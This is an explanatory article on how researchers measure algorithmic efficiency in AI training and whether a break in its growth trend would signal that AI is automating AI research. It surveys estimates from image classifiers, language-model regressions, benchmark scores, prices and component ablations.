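# Trend breaks in measured algorithmic efficiency as a signal of automated AI research

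## What algorithmic efficiency is and why its growth rate matters

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to train an AI model to a fixed level of performance. It rises when researchers find better network designs and training procedures, so a model that once needed a large cluster of chips later needs a much smaller one, even if the chips have not improved.

The level of algorithmic efficiency matters mainly because it affects what AI systems cost to build and who can afford to build them. Its growth rate has drawn attention because AI developers now hand part of their own research to AI systems. If that speeds up the research, the yearly gain in efficiency should grow, and a plot of efficiency against time should bend upward. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) include compute efficiency among fourteen metrics for tracking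 how far AI has taken over AI research. They expect "large and sustained increases in compute efficiency" if automation speeds up the search for better algorithms and data.

### Compute, efficiency and multipliers

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For language models there is a handy approximation, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use in *Algorithmic progress in language models*:

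C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A faster chip performs the same number of operations in less time, so counting operations keeps hardware gains out of the measurement.

To measure algorithmic efficiency, an analyst holds performance still and watches the compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020) set out this approach for neural networks in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Let C(t) be the least training compute that reaches some chosen score with the methods of year t. Efficiency relative to a base year t₀ is then

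A(t) = C(t₀) / C(t)

and A = 4 means that a quarter of the original compute now suffices.

The transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that today's language models use, is an example of an innovation that raises A. Many earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and kept a running summary. A transformer compares the tokens of a passage with each other directly and can process them in parallel during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an LSTM needs 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute to predict text with a certain accuracy and a transformer needs 2 × 10¹⁹. The transformer's compute multiplier is then 5, because it needs one fifth as much training compute to reach the same accuracy.

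In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the term using training costs. With a 2x multiplier, a score on a coding task that used to cost $10 million to reach costs $5 million. He says most multipliers are small, around 1.2x, while some reach 2x and an occasional one reaches 10x. Small multipliers add up quickly if they compound, since six gains of 1.2x make about 3x. But they do not always compound, and Hernandez and Brown warn that efficiency gains can combine in ways that are hard to predict. The product of separately measured multipliers may therefore overstate the gain from using them all together.

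Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If a developer uses four times the compute of the base year and efficiency has risen fivefold, effective compute has grown 20 times. With the old methods, an equally good model would have needed 20 times the old compute. Amodei notes that companies spend the savings from efficiency on smarter models rather than keeping them. Few developers therefore retrain last year's flagship model to measure how much its training cost has fallen, and outsiders usually have to infer efficiency from models that differ in size, data and ability at once.

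A multiplier can also depend on the size of the training run. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), explains this with a plot of capability against training compute on a log scale. Some innovations shift the whole line to the left by a constant distance, so they save the same factor of compute for small and large models. Others, called scale-dependent innovations, make the line steeper, so their compute saving grows with the size of the run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the deliberately extreme hypothetical of an algorithm worth 2x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000x at 10²⁵. A multiplier for such an algorithm means almost nothing unless the scale is given with it.

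Software progress is the broader term, covering every gain that does not come from more or better hardware. It includes gains from better data and from post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a model that reasons step by step. Many estimates of "algorithmic progress" also include gains from better data, so Ho thinks the phrase is probably a misnomer.

### Halving times, yearly factors and acceleration

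Researchers state the speed of efficiency growth in two ways. One is the halving time h, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. The other is a factor per year, g. The conversion is

g = 2^(12/h)

Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of about eight months for language models. That is 1.5 halvings a year, so g = 2^1.5, or about 2.8x a year.

If the rate of progress doubles, the halving time drops to four months. A year then contains three halvings, so the yearly factor becomes 2³ = 8, which is about 2.8 squared. The factor is squared because each half of the year now brings the 2.8-fold gain that previously took a full year, and the two gains multiply.

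The acceleration factor captures this. It is the new growth rate divided by the old one, both in logarithms:

acceleration factor = ln(g_new) / ln(g_old) = h_old / h_new

An acceleration factor of 2 means that two years of past progress now fit into one. Because the factor is a ratio of logarithms, doubling the annual growth rate from 2.8x to 5.6x gives a factor of only about 1.7. Doubling from a higher rate gives a smaller factor. Going from 10x to 20x a year gives just 1.3, and a factor of 2 would require 100x a year.

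| Halving time | Factor per year | Factor over two years | Acceleration factor, from an 8-month baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7x | 2.8x | 0.5 |
| 8 months | 2.8x | 8x | 1 |
| 6 months | 4x | 16x | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 8x | 64x | 2 |
| 2 months | 64x | 4,096x | 4 |

### A jump in level and a change in slope

On a log scale, steady growth in efficiency is a straight line. A single large innovation shifts the line up without changing its slope. Faster research should produce a trend break, which is a lasting change in the slope.

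A one-time jump in efficiency and a lasting increase in its growth rate can look identical for quite a while. Suppose two developers have each been improving efficiency 2.8x a year. On January 1, the first finds a single innovation worth 2.8x, then continues at the old pace. The second doubles its exponential growth rate from that day on, to about 8x a year. After one year, both are at 8x their starting level. After two, the first is at about 23x and the second at 64x. An analyst who compares only the beginning and end of the first year cannot tell which developer has sped up for good.

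### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

It also matters whether a series tracks catch-up progress or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match an ability that some model has already reached. An analyst can measure it fairly directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the part of the best models' improvement that comes from better software. Measuring it requires knowing how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach today's best score, and usually nobody has run that experiment. Hernandez and Brown point out that the first system to reach a new ability may owe it to algorithms that saved enormous amounts of compute, and that a series starting from that system leaves those savings out.

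Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress for reasons that have little to do with frontier research. For example, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Ho observes that the usual accounting counts only the small model's own training compute and ignores the large model that produced the data, so measured efficiency jumps. But distillation alone cannot produce a model more capable than the large one. Frontier progress is more relevant to whether AI is speeding up AI research, but it is also harder to observe.

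One way around this difficulty is to track ability directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many standard tests of AI systems, called benchmarks, to place models on a single scale. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI, which the evaluation group METR used in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Either index can rise because a developer used more compute or because its software improved, so researchers need to account for growth in training compute before they can confidently attribute a steeper rise to efficiency.

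### The loop from AI research work to better AI

The worry, or the hope, is that AI research could come to feed on its own results. The supposed loop has four steps.

1. AI systems do research work. Chan and colleagues divide this work into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them and analysing the results. An AI system can help with one stage or, in principle, carry out all of them.
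2. The research yields compute multipliers, such as a better network design or a better training procedure.
3. The developer builds these into its next training run. Effective compute rises, and the resulting model is more capable than the same hardware would otherwise have produced.
4. The better model takes over more of the research work, or does it better, and the loop starts again.

The strength of the first step depends on researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's effective output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets an uplift of 4 to mean that a company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them and have its staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

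An uplift of 4 does not make research as a whole four times faster, because the pace of research also depends on compute, as METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) stresses. Experiment compute is the computation a developer spends on testing ideas, as opposed to final training runs or serving users. It is hard to reduce, because many ideas that look good in a small model fail in a large one, and the only sure way to find out is a large test. Faster researchers may therefore just wait longer for chips. The yield of the second step then depends on the returns to research, r, which is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research inputs. Whether the loop could sustain itself, with each round at least as fast as the one before, depends largely on r and on how much experiment compute limits the pace of research.

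Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes "closing the loop" as a future stage in which AI agents build and train models on their own. For now, according to the essay, AI systems do much of the engineering and can run well-specified experiments, while people still make most of the decisions about what to work on.

### Where the loop would show, and when

A measured efficiency series detects the loop at its third step. Lines of code, staff surveys and similar measures can detect a change at the first step, but they don't show whether the extra work made models better. An efficiency series provides evidence of this, because a multiplier changes it only if the multiplier works in a real model. However, the series misses research that makes models cheaper to run. Such research also strengthens the loop, because the developer can afford more AI workers, but it doesn't change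 training efficiency.

Waiting for the third step causes delay. Suppose new AI tools double the pace of research in January. The first extra ideas pass small tests in spring and larger ones in summer, go into a training run in autumn, and reach the public in a finished model the following winter. Benchmark scores come after that. Outside analysts then have one data point, perhaps with a rough guess at the model's training compute, which is not enough to establish a slope. The developer can see its own multipliers sooner, in its test runs, though the small runs are the most likely to mislead.

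A bend in the trend can have several causes besides AI doing research. More experiment compute lets the same researchers test more ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also raises the possibility that measured efficiency can rise without a new discovery, because larger training runs get more out of scale-dependent innovations that developers already use. A larger staff can find more efficiency improvements, with or without AI help. A new training method can bring fast gains for a while. Amodei wrote that when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, they were spending so little on it that modest increases brought large improvements. That situation ends once spending catches up. Better data can also bring fast gains, whether developers buy it, filter it or generate it with another model. The measurement itself can change too, because analysts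 replace an exhausted benchmark or because developers start tuning their models to the tests. Some of these causes overlap with automated research. For example, if an AI system writes the filter that cleans the training data, the gain counts as both better data and automated research.

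## Statistical estimates of efficiency growth since 2012

To infer efficiency growth from existing models, analysts collect each model's release date, training compute and test score, estimate how much of the improvement in scores came from extra compute, and attribute the rest to better software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, compares this to how economists measure productivity growth, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital cannot account for. Both methods measure what is left over, so any mistake about the effect of compute, or of labour and capital, becomes an error in the estimate.

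Analysts estimate efficiency growth in two main ways. One, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls "lines on a graph", is to pick a score, find the successive models that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and fit a line through them. The other is to write an equation linking score, compute and date, and fit it to all the models at once. The first method needs few assumptions but often leaves only a handful of points per line. The second uses more of the data, but its estimated rate will be wrong if the equation is wrong.

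### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown retrained popular open-source image classifiers and recorded how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet, the leading image-recognition network of 2012. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute required fell 44-fold, or about 1.7x a year, halving roughly every 15 months. They also found that a 2017 transformer matched the English-to-French translation score of a 2014 network with 61 times less compute, or about 3.9x less a year. On a log scale, the translation rate is two and a half times the image rate, although both figures come from the same researchers and the same decade.

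Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, took the second approach. They fitted an equation to published image classifiers, with separate terms for compute, data and time. By their estimate, as Ho and colleagues summarise it, better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), an efficiency gain of about 2.5x a year. Algorithms accounted for between 25% and 70% of the total improvement.

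Much of the gap between the two halving times for vision, 15 months and nine, probably comes from the method. Hernandez and Brown followed a single, fairly low bar (AlexNet's score), while Erdil and Besiroglu used models at many levels of accuracy. The two studies cover largely the same years, so the gap shouldn't be read as progress speeding up by a factor of 1.7.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

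Ho and colleagues applied the equation approach to language models. They gathered more than 400 models tested on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. About 231 of these had the necessary information on model size, amount of training text, publication date and test result.

They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts how well a model performs from its size and its training data:

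L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language is not fully predictable. The second term is the error from having only N parameters, and the third is the error from having only D tokens of training text. A and B set the size of these two errors, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each shrinks as the model or the dataset grows.

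This formula describes one training recipe at one moment. To let recipes improve, Ho and colleagues multiplied each of the two shrinkable errors by a factor that decays with the year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

The constants p and q describe how fast better methods reduce each error. A model with N parameters in a later year then performs as if it had more of them. Its effective number of parameters grows by a factor of e^(p/α) a year, and its effective data by e^(q/β) a year. The corresponding doubling times are

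T_N = (α / p) · ln 2 and T_D = (β / q) · ln 2

Because training compute is roughly 6ND, the growth rates of effective parameters (N) and effective data (D) add up to the growth rate of effective compute (C). Their doubling times therefore satisfy 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every eight.

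Each doubling time comes from dividing a scaling exponent by a rate of improvement over time. The regression estimates both from the same models. Newer models tend to use both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, A and B differ between the three text collections, but the rates of progress do not. They dropped E because their data could not estimate it precisely and leaving it out hardly changed the result. This version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

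Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, their rate implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, but no comparison in their data shows a saving close to that size. They also cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, since both let a model learn more from the same number of tokens.

Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI research, has raised a more basic objection. In the equation, everyone publishing on a given date has equally good software, but some developers are actually ahead of others. Whitfill argued that ignoring this could bias the estimate in either direction. Ho, who reports the argument for Epoch AI, calls it potentially "quite devastating" and says the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

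### Whether the rate changed before 2023

The equation has a single growth rate for the whole period, so it cannot show a change in that rate. Ho and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the rate could differ before and after a cutoff year. They repeated this for cutoffs from 2016 to 2020.

Progress was much faster after the cutoff when it was set at the start of 2017, but usually only slightly faster with the other cutoffs. The paper reports no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but says its test was too weak to rule out a smaller one.

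The apparent change of slope in 2017 may reflect a one-time gain from the transformer, which appeared that year, rather than faster research. The data before 2017 are also sparse, so the earlier rate is estimated from few models.

To estimate that gain, they added a term that lowers the reducible part of the loss by a fixed proportion for every transformer. The estimated reduction was 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, matching that reduction without a transformer would take about 7.2 times the compute, with a wide interval of 3.3 to 45.7 times. At the average rate of progress, a 7.2x gain takes nearly two years. They also tried to estimate the rate from non-transformers alone, which would have removed the jump, but this left them with about half the data and an interval that included negative halving times.

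Under later cutoffs, the years after 2017 barely stand out from those before, though they should if the transformer had permanently raised the pace of research. The evidence fits a one-time jump in efficiency better than a trend break, but it is too noisy to be conclusive.

### What the error bars allow

This estimate has two published intervals. The first version of the paper gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The version that Ho and colleagues presented in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The second interval is wider, although a 90% interval would normally be narrower than a 95% one. Ho later explained that the wider interval came from updated data and that the central estimate stayed the same.

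The table converts these halving times into yearly factors.

| Halving time | Factor per year | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64x | Fast end of the NeurIPS interval |
| 4 months | 8x | Central rate, doubled |
| 5 months | 5.3x | Fast end of the first interval |
| 8 months | 2.8x | Central estimate |
| 14 months | 1.8x | Slow end of the first interval |
| 22 months | 1.5x | Slow end of the NeurIPS interval |

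The doubled rate, with its halving time of four months, falls slightly outside the first interval but well inside the second, the NeurIPS interval. Even a fourfold acceleration would only just reach the edge of the NeurIPS interval. Someone who trusts that interval could not use a new estimate at the doubled rate, 8x a year, as evidence that anything had changed.

That comparison makes an acceleration look easier to detect than it is, because it ignores the error in the new estimate. Both intervals are roughly symmetrical on a log scale, so the effect of including error in both windows is easy to approximate. If the two windows had independent errors as large as those in the first interval, the acceleration factor would have to reach about 2.1 before a standard 95% test could detect the difference. With errors as large as those in the NeurIPS interval, it would have to reach about 7.5.

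Some errors would cancel if an analyst used one dataset and one equation to compare efficiency growth in a recent window with growth in the decade before. For instance, a mistake about the value of compute would distort both rates in the same direction. But the recent rate has a larger error, because a recent window is usually short and contains few models with known training compute.

### Newer estimates from test scores

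Text prediction has become a poor measure of recent models' abilities. Developers now put much of their effort into post-training, which can make a model far better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting Wikipedia text. Newer estimates therefore use benchmark scores.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale covering 179 models. (The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled and regularly updated version of this scale.) They then related capability C to training compute F:

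C = k · log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from a given increase in compute, and b is the quality of the software. To keep software progress out of the estimate, k was measured within families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency factor is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

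The growth estimate is sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The estimate is about 4x a year for LLaMA 2, which has a k of 0.20, and about 20x a year for LLaMA 3.1, which has a k of 0.12. Across the three families, the intervals run from 1x to 50x.

Other reasonable choices also change the central estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues got 9x when they tracked the models with the best software rather than those with the highest capability. When they estimated k from all models together, they got 2.7x or 3.5x, depending on which frontier they followed. They expect this last method to give too low a figure, because newer models have both better software and more compute, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute.

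They also estimated efficiency growth directly by fitting lines to models of similar capability that used less and less compute. The median across ten capability bands was around 10x a year, with a range of 2x to 400x. The estimate was 2x for both of the highest bands. If efficiency growth had recently accelerated sharply, those bands might have had the higher estimates, although each contained only six to eight models.

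*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher figure. Scher drew similar lines for models from 2023 to 2025, measuring capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. His weighted average across capability levels was 57x a year, a halving time of about two months, and the median was 16x.

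One reader objected that two models were driving the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had a reputation for making up for inefficient training with enormous amounts of compute. If such a model is the first to reach a score, almost any model that reaches it later looks like a breakthrough in efficiency. For example, Grok 3 was the first point on one of Scher's lines, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute, a difference too large to be explained by a week of progress in the field.

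Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x, and the median stayed at 16x. The reader accepted that his claim had been wrong but still considered the method unreliable, because the yearly factors for single capability levels ranged from about 2x to about 30,000x. He also wanted separate figures for catching up with inefficient models like Grok and with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

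The method also favors models whose training compute has been underestimated, because it always picks the model with the least compute. Outsiders have to guess this figure for many models, and those with low guesses are the most likely to end up on the line. The scores are a problem too, since Scher used each reasoning model at its highest effort setting. He checked his result against two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. The newer one came seven and a half months later and beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, a pace of roughly 40x a year. But it wrote much longer answers, which made it more expensive to run and offset part of the saving in training.

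Scher's best guess for catch-up progress, after weighing other evidence, is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. His critic also thought 3x was too low for catch-up progress. The two made fairly close forecasts of how much the compute needed for a certain score would fall in the year to September 2026. Scher predicted a 20-fold fall and his critic about 13-fold.

Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho judged that overall efficiency grows about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. This estimate is meant to include post-training, for which there is too little public data to fit a trend. He supports it by noting that quite different methods all give several-fold yearly savings. For example, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests growth of 2x to 5x a year. He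 calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day.

### Prices as a yardstick

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of unknown training compute by looking at what customers pay. It uses language model prices from April 2024 to October 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model through a whole benchmark. This includes the cost of the extra text that reasoning models write, which a price per token would miss.

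Prices can fall because of competition as well as better technology. To limit the effect of competition, these estimates use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leaving sellers little room for a markup. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of a given score fell 4.6x a year among the best-value open models. Hardware of a given performance was getting about 30% cheaper each year. Adjusting for this leaves a 3.2x annual fall in cost, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 6.8x. A set of competition mathematics problems gave 3.3x.

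These figures depend on which models are included. If the sample isn't restricted to best-value models, the adjusted figure for open models on GPQA Diamond drops to 0.85x, meaning that a given score became slightly more expensive, though the interval includes 1x, or no change. Across all models, open and closed, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31x a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7x.

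The 3x figure also concerns the cost of running models rather than training them. With the usual balance between model size and data, a model's running cost per token grows with the square root of its training compute, so a developer who could reach the same score with a ninth of the training compute would end up with a model about a third of the size. If running costs fell only because models got smaller in this way, a 3x annual fall in running costs would imply a 9x annual fall in the training compute needed for the same score. In practice, developers often train small models for longer than this balance suggests to make them cheaper to run, so there is no fixed conversion between the two.

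### Comparing the windows

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, relating scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. They estimate that progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last of three release periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 19 or 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5x a year.

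| Source | Models from | Domain | Yardstick | Factor per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Images | Compute to match AlexNet | 1.7x | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012 to about 2022 | Images | Fitted equation | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Language | Text prediction, fitted equation | 2.8x | 1.8x–5.3x (95%); NeurIPS version 1.5x–64x (90%) |
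| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Language, no reasoning models | MMLU-Pro | About 3.5x | None for the yearly factor |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, equation | Up to 2025 | Language | 38 benchmarks combined | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct | Up to 2025 | Language | Compute at similar capability | 10x (median) | 2x–400x across bands |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Language | Compute at similar capability | 16x (median), 57x (mean) | 2x–30,000x across levels |
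| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Language, open-weight | Running cost on GPQA Diamond | 3.2x | 1.5x–6.8x (90%) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement of February 2026 | Language | All training compute | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

Someone who reads only the third row and the MIRI row would see efficiency growth rise from 2.8x a year to between 16x and 57x, an acceleration factor of about 2.7 to 3.9. The difference between these rows also appears in policy writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at 2x to 6x a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about governments' ability to restrain AI, gives 3x to 60x.

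But the rows differ in more than date. The early estimate measures text prediction after pre-training, while the later one measures benchmark scores after post-training. The later one also follows whichever model used the least compute and includes distilled models. Any of these differences would raise the figure even if research had continued at the same pace.

In *Rosetta Stone*, Ho, Denain and colleagues applied different methods to the same collection of models and obtained central estimates between 2.7x and 10x. In logarithms, the highest is 2.3 times the lowest. An analyst who used the method with the lowest estimate for an early period and the one with the highest for a later period could therefore report a doubling in the pace of progress that had not occurred.

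Mertens and colleagues found an even wider spread. Besides the 7.5-fold saving shared by the industry, they tracked the smallest model that could score a modest 15% after correcting for guessing. The compute such a model needed fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. At the top of the range, they attributed 80% to 90% of performance to training compute, which had grown about 5,000-fold between the best early model and the best late one. Very fast catch-up and modest frontier progress can evidently occur together.

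Agreement between rows can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources give similar halving times of six, seven and a half, and eight months: Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year, the price-based estimate, and the estimate from text prediction. They describe different quantities, so their closeness does not show that any of them has stayed constant.

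The case for a speed-up is weaker when the measure of progress is held fixed. Eli Lifland, in *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, found that estimates at a fixed level of text prediction or benchmark performance mostly fall between 2.5x and 3.5x a year. His own estimate for all software progress is higher, about 6.3x, partly because it includes post-training. He also quotes an informal guess from Ho that progress in text prediction alone had been somewhat slower than 3x a year over the previous two or three years. If that is right, progress on the measure that Ho and colleagues used up to 2023 has not sped up, and the higher recent totals come from post-training and data. Ho thinks total software progress may have accelerated with the rise of post-training, but he says he does not know the earlier rate on that broader measure, which would be needed to confirm an acceleration.

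### Tests within a single dataset

Applying one method to consecutive periods is a cleaner way to look for a trend break. The regression by Mertens and colleagues allows this, although they did not set out to test for acceleration. Compared with models from October 2022 to September 2023, models from the next nine months needed 7.8 times less compute for the same score, and models from July 2024 to March 2025 needed 7.5 times less. All of the shared gain therefore came between the first two periods.

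This does not establish that progress stopped, because the uncertainty on each step is large and the analysis leaves out reasoning models, the main innovation of the second step. The result also depends heavily on which developers and models go into the regression. The same formula gives a saving of about 51x by the last period when applied to the coefficients for major developers' larger models, but only about 1.7x for the same developers' smaller models. As with k in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, much of this gap comes from the estimated value of compute, which is less than half as large for the larger models.

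Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of comparison to models from 2026 in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score developers could typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted this boundary to earlier generations of models and then checked whether later generations stayed within it. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the prediction. In mathematical reasoning, later models kept exceeding the boundary.

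Zhang and colleagues did not convert this into a yearly efficiency factor. Still, a general efficiency gain of 10x a year would be hard to reconcile with a boundary that does not move on most tasks, unless scores on those tasks had already leveled off near the maximum. The advance in mathematics fits better with gains from particular kinds of post-training than with a general rise in training efficiency.

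All the yearly factors in the table that come from data rest on models released before 2026. Karthik Tadepalli of the Centre for the Governance of AI still had to use such figures in October 2026, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He combined four of them, relying mainly on the price-based estimate, to get about 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. He then used this estimate to model whether AI progress could keep accelerating without additional computers or human researchers. In his simulations, this never happened in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85% of cases in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all his other inputs together.

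## Experiments that test innovations one at a time

Researchers who run regressions on past models have to infer how much of each improvement came from compute. In an experiment, they set the compute themselves. They can train one model with an innovation and one without it, keep everything else the same, and see how much compute the innovation saves. But few people outside the largest companies can afford to do this with large models, so researchers who publish such experiments use tiny models and extrapolate to larger ones.

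The most thorough of these studies is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, who also produced the price-based estimate. They looked for the innovations that could account for the 22,000-fold saving implied by Ho and colleagues' regression.

### Swapping out the parts of a small transformer

Gundlach's team started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, built from components that are standard today. They replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, retrained the model, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach. Researchers call this an ablation. They also retuned the learning rate, which sets how far training adjusts the parameters at each step, because a component can look worse than it is when the settings don't suit it.

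| Newer component | Older alternative | Purpose | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block | Normalization after it | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | Sets how training adjusts each parameter | 1.67x |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Marks where each token stands in the text | 1.44x |
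| SwiGLU activation | GeLU | Nonlinear step inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Lowers the learning rate during training | Under 1.05x |

None of these reaches 2x, and their combined effect is smaller than you would expect from the separate figures. Undoing four of the changes at once should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured difference was only 1.33x on the fitted curves, or 2.7x when the team compared individual training runs. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. The swap therefore exaggerates how much engines have improved.

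The full step from an LSTM to the modern transformer saved 7.9x at this scale. The team did not test three other improvements, for which published estimates are about 2x for mixture-of-experts models (networks in which only a few of many subnetworks process each token), 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all four figures gives about 76x, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000x.

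### Savings that grow with scale

Gundlach's team then tested whether the savings were larger in larger models. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers with the older components, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. For each family they fitted a curve:

L − E = A · C^(−α)

The team set E, again the error that no model can remove, at 1.9. The scaling exponent α, which here applies to total training compute, was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the compute saved by switching from the retro to the modern one hardly depends on scale. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as compute grows.

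The multiplier M between an old and a new method then grows with the new method's training compute:

M(C) ∝ C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

For the LSTM and the modern transformer, the exponent is about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute makes the multiplier about 2.4 times as large. Extrapolating to typical training compute in 2017, the team estimates a saving of around 77x.

Gundlach's team found a second scale-dependent gain in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. An influential 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model named Chinchilla, showed that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach's team used the two papers' formulas to calculate the compute savings from switching to the 2022 advice, without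 training any models. The calculated savings are 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7x at 10²³. The actual savings may have been smaller, since it is unclear how many developers followed the 2020 advice.

| Innovation | Compute multiplier at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (2023 scale) | Treated as growing with scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | Yes |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | Yes |
| All others, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | No |
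| Total | About 3,360x | |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone for 72%. If this is roughly right, the apparently steady algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 came largely from one architecture and one correction, both of which became more valuable as training runs grew.

### The remaining gap

The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOP and reached 21,400x, which seemed to account for nearly all of the 22,000x. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, found that match puzzling because the paper had left out known improvements, such as the techniques that let models handle long texts. In the current version, those improvements could account for part of the remaining gap.

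Better data and tokenization could explain most of the gap. The team left both out of the total because the estimates are so uncertain, but 3x for data and 1.68x for tokenization would multiply to about 5x. Byrnes doubts the tokenization figure because he thinks it comes from comparing good practice with the odd choice of building a tokenizer from English text and using it on many languages.

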